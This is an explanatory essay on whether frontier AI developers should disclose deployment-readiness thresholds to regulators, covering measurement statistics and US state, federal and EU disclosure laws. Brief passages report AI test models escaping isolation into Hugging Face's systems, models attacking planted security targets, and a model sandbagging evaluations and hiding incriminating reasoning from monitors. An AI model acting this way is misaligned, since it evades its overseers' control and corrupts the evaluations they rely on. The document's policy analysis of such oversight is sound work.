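# Should AI developers have to disclose their internal deployment-readiness thresholds to regulators?

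## What a deployment-readiness threshold contains

A deployment-readiness threshold is the set of internal criteria an AI developer uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. Frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, test each new model for dangerous abilities before they offer it to customers. For example, they check whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon, or could break into well-defended computers on its own. If it could, the company adds precautions and tests those too. A person or committee then compares the evidence with the threshold and decides whether to release the model.

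OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which make the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, each publish a frontier AI framework, a written policy for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk from their models. Some laws now require one. With each major model, they also publish a transparency report, usually called a system card or model card, that summarizes the risk assessment. These documents are informative, but the companies often don't disclose the exact tests, the margin for error or the way they settle doubtful cases, which an outsider would need to check a decision. People disagree about whether regulators should be able to demand these details, and the answer depends partly on what the details are.

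A deployment-readiness threshold has four parts. The capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the developer's policy requires stronger precautions. The safeguard criterion is the standard those precautions must meet before a model with that ability may be deployed. The measurement rule specifies the tests, scoring and statistical margin that determine whether a threshold counts as met. The decision rule specifies who decides on release, on what evidence, and who may override the decision. A developer can publish any one of these without disclosing the others.

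Lawmakers also use "threshold" to mean the amount of training computation above which a statute applies to a model or its maker. This compute threshold is a single public number that determines whom the law covers, not whether a particular model is fit for release. A test score, such as a model refusing 91.5% of harmful requests, is a measurement. It becomes part of a threshold only when someone has set how high the score has to be.

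### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed public wording. Version 2 dates from April 2025, and OpenAI applied its wording to GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI promised in August 2026 to "evolve" the framework, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had begun. The Axios title refers to an incident in July, when OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

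OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability under the framework: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and "Critical" if it opens an unprecedented kind of route. Severe harm means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. In biology, a model is High if it gives someone with only a basic technical background "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with what that person could do with the tools of 2021. In cybersecurity, one way a model can reach Critical is by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

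These thresholds describe what a model could bring about in the world, and how they apply depends heavily on their adjectives. The biology threshold specifies the comparison (a novice with 2021 tools) but not how large an improvement counts as "meaningful". Two competent evaluators with the same results could both read the text correctly and still disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

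The self-improvement threshold comes closest to being numerical. One of OpenAI's two signs that a model has reached the Critical level in this category is that it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, for example) and sustains that pace for several months. Someone still has to judge what counts as a generation, though OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to its o3 model as an example.

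Google DeepMind also builds its framework on levels of ability, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, starts with identifying the levels at which a model would pose severe risks without additional precautions. On its *Frontier safety* page, the company commits to detecting when a model reaches such a level at any point in its life and to preparing mitigation plans in advance.

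Anthropic used to work in a similar way. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy paired capability levels with required precautions called AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the precautions in place in time. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July 2026, the longest run of provisions covers what Risk Reports contain, how Anthropic publishes and redacts them, and how outside reviewers get access. The AI Safety Levels now have an appendix of notes. Someone looking for Anthropic's threshold therefore has to read the reports as well as the policy, and the public version of a report may be redacted.

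### Safeguard criteria

OpenAI will not deploy a model at the High level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. Its framework refers to further standards for security, misuse and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions), and includes illustrative safeguards and ways to assess them. The 2025 text did not yet specify safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI acknowledged this and said that, at the Critical level, it would halt further development until it had specified them.

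OpenAI had to fill that blank when it declared that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, required the safeguards to "robustly prevent" malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or from carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. The safeguards also had to detect and contain harmful actions that the model might take on its own. As evidence, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where evaluators tried to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber work, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, evaluators planted tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving its assigned task. Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to reach them in 56% of runs, while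 Astra did so in none.

OpenAI concluded that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. It may well have been right, but the post gives no figure that would have led to the opposite conclusion, so readers can't tell whether 85% refusals would have been enough. The omission is defensible because refusal is one of several safeguards (classifiers also block dangerous exchanges, and investigators look for abusive accounts afterwards), so a pass mark for refusals alone could mislead. OpenAI also promised more detail in the system card. However, the post omits similar information about training. OpenAI had held back a large training run and restarted it on 28 August, once it had put "new safety and security requirements" in place. The post describes the areas these covered, such as network isolation and monitoring, but not the level that counted as adequate in each.

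Google DeepMind introduced a stricter security standard, Security Level 2+, according to an analysis of the April update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Such labels show outsiders how the company ranks its precautions. Outsiders also need the measurement rule to determine whether a given model's protections reach the level.

### Measurement rules, and an invented example

Suppose a lab's rule is to release a model if it succeeds on fewer than 20% of hazardous test tasks. The lab writes 60 tasks, and the model succeeds on 6. Does the model qualify for release?

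The observed rate of 10% is well below 20%, so the model passes if the lab compares those two figures. But 60 tasks are a small sample of the hazardous things users might ask for, and a model with a true success rate well above 10% could score this low by chance. The exact 95% confidence interval for 6 successes in 60 tasks runs from about 3.8% to about 20.5%. Its upper end is the highest true rate at which a result of 6 or fewer would still occur at least 2.5% of the time. If the lab compares that upper end with 20%, the model fails.

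Other choices are equally defensible. The lab cares only about underestimating the danger, so it could use a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% allowance for error on that side. The bound is then about 18.8%, and the model passes. The model also passes under the textbook shortcut, which treats the errors as following a bell curve and gives 17.6%. People use this approximation, though it is poor with so few successes. The two exact methods disagree because a true rate of exactly 20% would produce 6 or fewer successes about 3.1% of the time, which is too often for a rule that allows 2.5% but acceptable for one that allows 5%.

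| What the invented lab compares with 20% | Value for 6 of 60 | Result | Most successes that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed rate | 10.0% | pass | 11 |
| Upper end of 95% interval, bell-curve shortcut | 17.6% | pass | 7 |
| One-sided exact 95% bound | 18.8% | pass | 6 |
| Upper end of exact 95% interval | 20.5% | fail | 5 |

So "fewer than 20%" can mean that the lab tolerates eleven successes or only five. A regulator who knew only the 20% figure could not reproduce the lab's decision, even with the raw result. The number of tasks also matters. With 60 successes in 600 tasks, the observed rate is still 10%, but the upper end of the exact interval drops to about 13% and the model passes under every rule in the table. With only 20 tasks, the strictest rule would not allow even one success, because 1 in 20 gives an upper end of about 25%.

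The arithmetic is simple, but it starts from a count of successes that the lab can change in several ways, including by changing how many attempts the model gets at each task. If a model has an independent 10% chance of solving each task on each try, and the evaluators count a task as solved when any of ten tries works, the expected success rate is 65%. METR's *Common Elements* (2025), a survey of safety policies by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists as one element the policies share an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate the model's full abilities. Evaluators call this elicitation. A lab could state that intention and still allow either one try or a hundred.

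A threshold also includes the configuration in which the model is tested. OpenAI's published results on Astra's ability to write exploits came from a version with special access for vetted defenders, not from the version that ordinary customers get. Testing that version is a sensible way to measure the worst the model can do, but it doesn't test the product as sold. In the invented example, a lab that ran its 60 tasks with the safeguards on would measure the model and the safeguards together, and might report 6 successes where the model alone would have had 30.

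The tasks may also need replacing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new set from 20 more recent high-severity flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The new set was probably an improvement, but such replacements mean that the test behind a threshold can change from one model to the next while the published wording stays the same.

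A low score reassures the invented lab only if the model performed as well as it could. Deliberately underperforming on a test is called sandbagging, and OpenAI's framework lists two responses to it: find a way of testing that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper bound for the model's real ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reported that when the company's testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform in evaluations without detection. Statistics gives no help in deciding how much a lab should add to an observed 10% to allow for sandbagging.

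### Decision rules

Someone then has to act on the result. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior OpenAI staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The public learns more from this procedure than from a bare promise to be careful, because it shows that executives may overrule the advisory group.

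How the people in those roles behave is harder to find out. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes testimony from the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board committee, testified that it had twice formally requested a delay of models and had many other times asked for more information or data before a final review. The committee's power was already public, but its use of that power came out only through the lawsuit.

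OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and that the review covers the safeguards as well as the model.

The first step, from isolated research to everyday use by staff, is a large one because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Before this step, OpenAI tests the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and its monitorability (how easily a monitor can catch it misbehaving). A model that writes out its intention to cheat while it reasons is easier to monitor than one that does not. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting round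 a security restriction. Others replay past work from Codex, the company's coding assistant, to see how the new model would have acted. In its overview of Astra's safety, OpenAI called its alignment evaluation before internal use "blocking", so a bad result can stop the model from being released to staff.

Before the second move, to public release, the model undergoes more evaluations and automated attacks on its safeguards, and outsiders test the most capable models. OpenAI also reviews the alerts its monitors raised while staff were using the model. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and the board committee again has oversight. If the evidence falls short of the standard, the company may stop training or withhold the release.

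OpenAI therefore applies at least two readiness thresholds to a model, one before staff use it and one before release. It publishes the system card at the second. 日本時事新聞 names the kinds of test used at both points but gives no pass marks. The precise figures it reports are about containment, such as the 35 seconds within which OpenAI can halt a research model's output.

The Astra release also shows that a worse result on one measure does not necessarily block a model's release. OpenAI reported that Astra was less monitorable than Sol because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to put incriminating information there. The company released it anyway, citing better alignment results and its monitoring of every outside use in which the model operates tools. That trade-off may have been reasonable, but the overview does not describe how OpenAI weighs monitorability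 against alignment, which an outsider would need to know to predict the next such decision.

The other two companies have published less about their decision rules, or published it more recently. Google DeepMind added a section on governance to its framework in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the update an improvement overall but calls that section thin, and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to anyone outside. Google DeepMind says it will involve external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves the company to decide when that is. Anthropic's written policy goes further. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 in February, it said one aim of the changes was transparency and accountability in its decision-making. Version 3.4 includes provisions on how the company selects external reviewers,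 when they see the material and what their review covers.

### Criteria that are not numbers

Real developers often have no figure to disclose, not even an ambiguous one like the invented lab's, and some of their reasons are good.

Expert judgement is the most common substitute. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, based on expert assessments and test results from the previous few days. By 1 September it had moved from "cannot rule out" to "meets", and the most telling evidence again came from the experts' work. With their guidance, Astra had built a complete attack on a hardened browser that ran commands on the underlying computer, and had combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to take full control from an ordinary user's account. A success rate would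 add little to these findings, since one working attack proves that the ability exists. Deciding that Astra met the definition still required judgement, because the published wording requires "many" hardened critical systems and the post describes one browser and one operating system.

The overall estimate of risk also draws on broader judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists literature reviews, market analyses and expert consultation alongside model evaluations as inputs for estimating the severity and probability of harm. OpenAI acknowledges in it that its approach to harmful manipulation is still at an early stage. OpenAI (2026) introduced the document in May as an account of how its practices fit new legal requirements, and added that the older *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI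 may therefore apply broader criteria than the ones it has written up for regulators.

To judge whether a model has reached a self-improvement threshold, developers may have to ask their own staff how much it helps them. OpenAI's High level in that category is a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024. No benchmark measures that directly. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that Anthropic reported a mean fourfold productivity gain among staff who used its Mythos Preview model. They cite the figure as an example of what a company can safely make public, not as a release criterion, but it illustrates what evidence about such a criterion would look like. That evidence is weak because people are poor judges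 of how long a task would have taken them without help, and a fourfold average could reflect a few enormous gains and many small ones. Charnock and colleagues add that the standard benchmarks for AI research may be close to saturation for the strongest models, which would make developers rely more on their staff's impressions.

A safety case deliberately replaces the single number with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write them. For the invented lab, the main claim might be that releasing the model will not noticeably raise the risk of a catastrophe. That claim would depend on several others: that the model rarely succeeds at hazardous tasks, that the 60 tasks resemble what an attacker would need, that the model was not underperforming on purpose, and that the safeguards would stop most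 of the remaining attempts. The result of 6 in 60 supports only the first. A reviewer might accept the case because the safeguards are strong, even though the upper end of the interval is 20.5%, or reject it even with a result of 2 in 60 because the tasks are unrealistic.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors is difficult, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody had planned for. The proposal covers training, but developers can use the same form of argument to justify a release. If a regulator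 asked a developer that did so for its threshold, the regulator would need to see the argument, the evidence for each claim, and why a named person or committee found the argument good enough.

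## What "disclosable" means and what the law now requires

A regulator needs a legal right to see a developer's thresholds. Three US states now have laws on frontier AI frameworks, the European Union has binding rules and an accompanying voluntary code, and a federal bill is before the US Congress. All of them require, or in the bill's case would require, developers to disclose something about their thresholds. But "disclose" covers several separate choices, and laws with nearly identical wording can give regulators quite different documents.

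### Five choices

Suppose the invented lab has written its whole threshold on one page: the 20% limit, the 60 tasks, the confidence interval, and the name of the executive who may overrule the result. A legislature that wants the page disclosed has to decide who receives it. It can require the lab to publish the page on a website, where everyone can read it, including rivals and attackers, or to file it confidentially with an agency. Some laws require the lab to show it only to a private auditor.

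The legislature also has to choose what triggers disclosure. It could require labs to file their thresholds routinely, without being asked. It could let officials request documents, which helps only officials who already have some reason to ask. Or it could let officials inspect the lab and look for documents the lab never mentioned.

If the agency receives the same redacted copy as the public, it learns nothing from the filing that isn't already on the website. A filing that arrives on release day is also too late to affect the release. Finally, the agency may be free to pass the filing on to another agency, a court, or anyone who makes a freedom-of-information request, so a lab that trusts the agency completely could still object to filing.

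### The measures and their status

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its central provision, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten matters. These include "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model.

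New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment brought it closer to California's SB 53. It adopted California's test for a large developer, more than $500 million in annual revenue, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The list of what a framework must cover is almost word for word California's, but the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* calls for a framework that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" these matters.

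Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits begin on 1 January 2028. The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also postpones the duty to publish a framework until 1 January 2028. It uses California's word "approaches" and omits New York's phrase "in detail".

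These laws ask companies to describe what they already do, which helped them pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS that covers the period up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state proposals won little support, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law.

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce those rules began a year later. The act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply, and providers that don't sign it must show compliance by other means. Signatories write a framework containing risk acceptance criteria, the tests for whether a risk is low enough to proceed. They also write a Model Report for each model,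 explaining why its risks are acceptable.

PolicySoup's *H.R. 9925 (119th)* dates the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, to 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with sponsors from both parties. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive filings and write rules. It would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on the disclosure of, among other things, the "results, methodologies, benchmarks, or thresholds" of safety tests. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets, though "new" could be read as sparing existing laws.

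Anthropic's draft is further from becoming law. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026, and Anthropic confirmed that it had written it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the company said within days that it would revise the draft. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) quotes a response from Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said that the draft had gone to a small number of congressional offices and left out some of what the company wants in law. The account of the draft here relies on Bot Mutiny and on Hashim's critical analysis, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

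| Measure | Who receives it | Trigger | Redaction | When due | Who may see it next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (in force) | The public | Routine publication | Developer may redact and keeps the original for five years | Transparency report by release | Anyone, for the published version |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The public; a state office too, if it makes a rule | Routine publication | As in SB 53 | Transparency report by release | Anyone, for the published version |
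| SB 315 (framework from January 2028) | The public and a private auditor | Routine publication; yearly audit | Auditor sees originals; the state gets a redacted audit report | Audit report within 30 days of the developer receiving it | Auditor must follow the developer's confidentiality terms |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The Commission's AI Office | Routine filing; the Commission can also request documents | None, unless national security law requires it | Framework within five business days of adoption; Model Report by release, with a short delay possible | Other authorities, subject to Article 78 |
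| FRONTIER Act (pending) | The public, the Under Secretary and, for the largest developers, an IVO | Routine filing; some material on request | Public copy may have redactions; Under Secretary gets the original | Framework a year after enactment; transparency report by release | IVO material exempt from freedom-of-information requests; other originals not expressly exempt |
| Anthropic's draft (not introduced) | Private evaluators; Commerce Department in emergencies | Periodic evaluation | No rule in Hashim's account | Warning within 72 hours of finishing an assessment | No rule in Hashim's account |

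### The redacted passage

California lets a developer make redactions that are "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for redacting allows, and keep the redacted text for five years. The section does not give officials the right to read that text. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months, but these concern the developer's internal use of its models.

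Another California statute probably fills part of the gap. Sections 11180 and 11181 of the state's Government Code let the head of a department subpoena documents in investigations within the department's jurisdiction. The Attorney General heads one of those departments and is the official who sues for penalties under SB 53. California courts don't require proof of a violation before enforcing such a subpoena, but the department must have legal authority for the inquiry and the documents must be reasonably relevant to it. The Attorney General could therefore probably obtain the retained original, and could certainly seek it in discovery after filing a lawsuit. The five-year rule preserves evidence for such a case. But the Attorney General would usually need a reason to open an investigation, and no California official would routinely read the original and notice that the margin for error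 was too thin.

New York's RAISE Act has the same redaction clause, but under section 1429 an office within the Department of Financial Services may also consider further reporting requirements, including "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office". The section doesn't specify whether the copies must be unredacted. If the office required unredacted copies by regulation, developers would routinely file them without a new statute. The right to redact in section 1421 applies when a developer "publishes documents", and sending an original to an agency is not publishing it. This would answer a developer's objection that a rulemaking clause can't override that right.

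Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to show unredacted text to an auditor, but not to the state. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including "all unredacted versions of materials published pursuant to this Act", though the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises without taking notes. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency receive only a redacted audit report, even if they ask for access. DLA Piper notes that the act gives no state body an explicit right to see the full report. The act does exempt unredacted audit reports "in the possession of the Agency or the Attorney General" from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently expected that the state might obtain one, perhaps through an investigation or because a developer volunteered it.

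Like California's SB 53, the FRONTIER Act lets a developer redact what it publishes if it explains why and keeps the redacted information for at least five years. Section 4(f)(2)(C) also requires the developer to send the Under Secretary "an unredacted copy of the publication in which such redaction is made", so a regulator would routinely receive the original. The public, however, could see less than under SB 53, because the bill adds the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" to the permitted grounds for redaction and omits California's requirement that a redaction be necessary. A safeguard criterion could easily count as a risk-prevention mechanism.

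The bill is less consistent about audits. It requires every large frontier developer to commission a yearly audit and publish the report with redactions, and it gives the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General access to the report "redacted consistent with subsection (f)". But subsection (f) gives the Under Secretary unredacted copies of whatever a developer publishes under section 4, which would include the audit report. The drafters may have copied the access clause from Illinois without noticing the conflict. A court would have to choose between the two provisions, or Congress could fix the conflict with a small change in wording.

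A second disclosure route would apply to "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the Under Secretary, and give it unredacted materials, records, systems and access to staff. The IVO would report to the developer and the Under Secretary simultaneously, at least every six months. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could also request the unredacted report and its "supporting materials". This route covers more than section 4(f) because those materials may include test results and internal analyses that the developer never meant to publish, but it depends on one of the officials making a request. Whether a good assessor makes the request unnecessary is a separate dispute.

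The EU's Code already requires signatories to give the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models, unredacted access to their framework and to each Model Report, except for redactions that national security laws require. The public gets only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Providers that haven't signed the Code are still subject to Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission request their documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance.

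### When it arrives, and where it goes next

None of these measures gives a regulator a waiting period to study the threshold before a model is released. California, New York and Illinois require the transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same phrase. A developer can therefore comply by publishing the report at the same time as it releases the model. The EU's Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market, although a signatory acting in good faith may in some circumstances file an interim version and complete it within 15 business days.

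The framework should at least be available earlier, since it applies to all of a company's models. But California gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change to it, with a justification. A company could relax a threshold on Monday, release a model under the relaxed threshold on Tuesday, and publish the change four weeks later. This carries some risk, because the company would still have to avoid misleading statements in the transparency report. The FRONTIER Act allows the same 30 days for the justification. It sets no deadline for sending the unredacted copy, although the Under Secretary could set one by regulation.

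New York lets its office share incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks with other government bodies, and it exempts the transmitted reports from the state's freedom-of-information law. That exemption does not mention full frameworks, so if the office later required them by regulation, a company would have to rely on the law's general protection for trade secrets.

The FRONTIER Act has a similar gap. Section 5(r) exempts "assessment reports, summaries, and supporting materials" from the federal Freedom of Information Act, but only if they reach the Under Secretary under section 5, the section on IVOs. Developers submit their unredacted frameworks and transparency reports under section 4, which has no such exemption. The bill also limits access to incident and catastrophic-risk reports to officials with a need to know, but it doesn't extend that limit to the unredacted documents.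 The Freedom of Information Act's own exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information could still protect them, but the agency would have to show that each withheld passage qualified. A developer would therefore face more uncertainty over the documents it must file routinely than over those it gives to an IVO. That seems backwards, and adding section 4(f) to the exemption would be an easy fix.

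State attorneys general may also opt in to receive IVO assessment reports under section 5(k), but section 5(j) directs developers to send them a redacted copy. The bill doesn't make clear whether section 5(k) entitles them to the full version. Its exemption also doesn't address state public records laws, which would govern a copy in a state office.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act is broader. It requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the act to protect confidential business information and trade secrets, and to request only data that is strictly necessary. Authorities can still exchange information, issue warnings, and share information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to adequate confidentiality. People can also request Commission documents under the EU's general access rules, which protect commercial interests unless an overriding public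 interest favours disclosure.

### Does a duty to describe thresholds reach the measurement rule?

An unredacted copy contains only what the developer wrote, so if a framework never mentions a confidence interval, the regulator won't receive one. The verb the law uses to define what developers must write therefore matters at least as much as the rule on redaction.

SB 53 covers the four parts of a deployment-readiness threshold unevenly. Its "thresholds" are capability thresholds, since the text defines them by their use in identifying dangerous capabilities. The phrase "adequacy of mitigations" covers the safeguard criterion, and the review that forms "part of the decision to deploy" covers the decision rule. No phrase specifically addresses the measurement rule. A regulator's best argument for including it rests on the word "assessing". A developer that has to describe how it approaches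 assessing a threshold must presumably explain which tests show whether a model has crossed it and how it interprets the results.

The developer would answer that "approaches" requires only an outline of the method. It could add that even the transparency report, which covers a particular model, need contain only "summaries" of assessments and their results. It would be odd if the general document had to include statistical detail that the report on a specific model may omit.

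The bill's history supports the developer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing, describes an earlier draft that required companies to publish a protocol that "describes in specific detail" their testing procedures. Companies would also have had to describe how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments and, if a deployment would pose a catastrophic risk, explain why they decided to go ahead. The committee proposed adding capability thresholds. The final law includes thresholds but omits "specific detail" and the reproducibility requirement. Courts often take such a deletion as a sign that the legislature decided against the requirement, though it can also reflect a compromise that left the meaning of the remaining words unsettled.

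SB 53 probably requires a developer to explain what kinds of test it uses and roughly how they bear on release, but probably not to publish the margin for error. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the design choices California still faces. It describes the law's approach as letting government bodies verify companies' claims. If so, a framework that omits its measurement rule serves that approach poorly, because officials can't check the claim that a model fell below the threshold.

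New York's wording is stronger. A court comparing the two statutes would have reason to give "in detail" some effect, and "handles" suggests actual practice more than "approaches" does. But the RAISE Act doesn't specify how much detail is required, so a developer could write ten pages about its tests without stating what score counts as a pass. The office could settle this under section 1429, which lets it make regulations to implement the act.

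The FRONTIER Act uses weaker language than either state's law. The framework it requires must include "information relating to how such developer carries out" several tasks, one of which is "identifying risk thresholds". To identify a threshold can mean to choose it or to name it. The first reading is more natural here, so a company might satisfy the clause by describing the committee that chooses its thresholds without revealing any of them. The next clause, which covers how the developer assesses a model "based upon such thresholds", is more useful to a regulator. The clause after that covers how the developer reviews the results to decide on deployment.

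Section 3(b) makes up for the loose language by directing the Under Secretary to issue minimum framework requirements for each item on the list within 180 days of enactment. A regulation could require frameworks to state the number of tasks, the scoring and the statistical bound. The companies would then have to write down the measurement rule, and the regulator would receive it under section 4(f) even if they redacted it from the public version. If the regulation only repeated the statute, the unredacted copy might be as vague as the published one.

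The EU's Code comes closest to directly requiring a measurement rule. Under it, signatories define measurable risk tiers, or other suitable criteria where tiers don't fit, and explain how they use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must also apply a safety margin that allows for the limits of their evaluations, such as failing to draw out a model's full abilities. In the Model Report, they must justify their conclusion and give details of the margin. Companies may choose their own statistical method.

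All three state laws also give developers a reason to put less detail in their frameworks. Each requires a company to comply with its own framework, and under the RAISE Act failing to do so can cost up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A promise to use the upper end of an exact 95% interval is easier to break than a promise to use "appropriately conservative statistical methods," and a breach is easier for the Attorney General to prove.

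### The 20% rule under each law

The invented lab's model succeeded on 6 of 60 tasks. It passes the 20% limit if judged by its observed rate of 10%, but fails if judged by the upper end of the exact 95% interval. In this example, the lab is large enough for each law to apply, each law is in force, and the lab's internal rule specifies the interval.

Under SB 53, the lab could publish a framework saying that it measures success on hazardous tasks, compares the result with a preset limit, and has senior staff review the comparison before release. That would arguably satisfy the law's "approaches" requirement even if the framework omitted the 20% figure and the interval. If the lab included them, it could redact them where necessary to protect trade secrets. The lab might then state in its transparency report that the model "remained below the threshold", and readers could not tell that the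 model had passed only because the lab switched to the observed rate.

If the framework mentions the exact interval, abandoning it is a material change that the lab must publish and justify within 30 days, and releasing the model before doing so could breach the framework. If the framework mentions only "fewer than 20%", the lab can change the calculation without changing the document. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, which might apply to a lab that switched methods so that its model would pass. But the law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, and many competent people would compare an observed rate with a limit.

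The formal result in Illinois would be much the same, but an auditor could see the internal rule and notice the discrepancy. Whether the auditor should report it again depends on the framework, because SB 315 has the auditor assess compliance with the section that contains the framework duty. A published promise to use the interval would make the release a reportable deviation, but the observed rate complies if the framework says only "fewer than 20%". The auditor might still criticise the lab's internal controls, and the lab might redact the numbers from the copy sent to the state.

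In New York, the lab would struggle to argue that it had described "in detail" how it assesses its threshold if it left out the limit. It would probably have to publish something like "we require a success rate below 20% on a set of expert-written tasks", unless it could justify a redaction. Whether it would also have to publish the exact interval is less clear. Since the choice of calculation reverses the outcome for this model, the office would have a good case for treating the interval as part of the required detail, and a better one if it first wrote a regulation saying so.

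Under Anthropic's draft, a private evaluator would periodically assess the lab and its models, and would warn the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment that found an "imminent enumerated risk". According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the test for blocking a model is a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A score of 6 in 60 would rarely prove that by itself, so the department might never learn which interval was used. According to Hashim, the department could not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. It therefore could not dictate which of the four calculations evaluators should accept.

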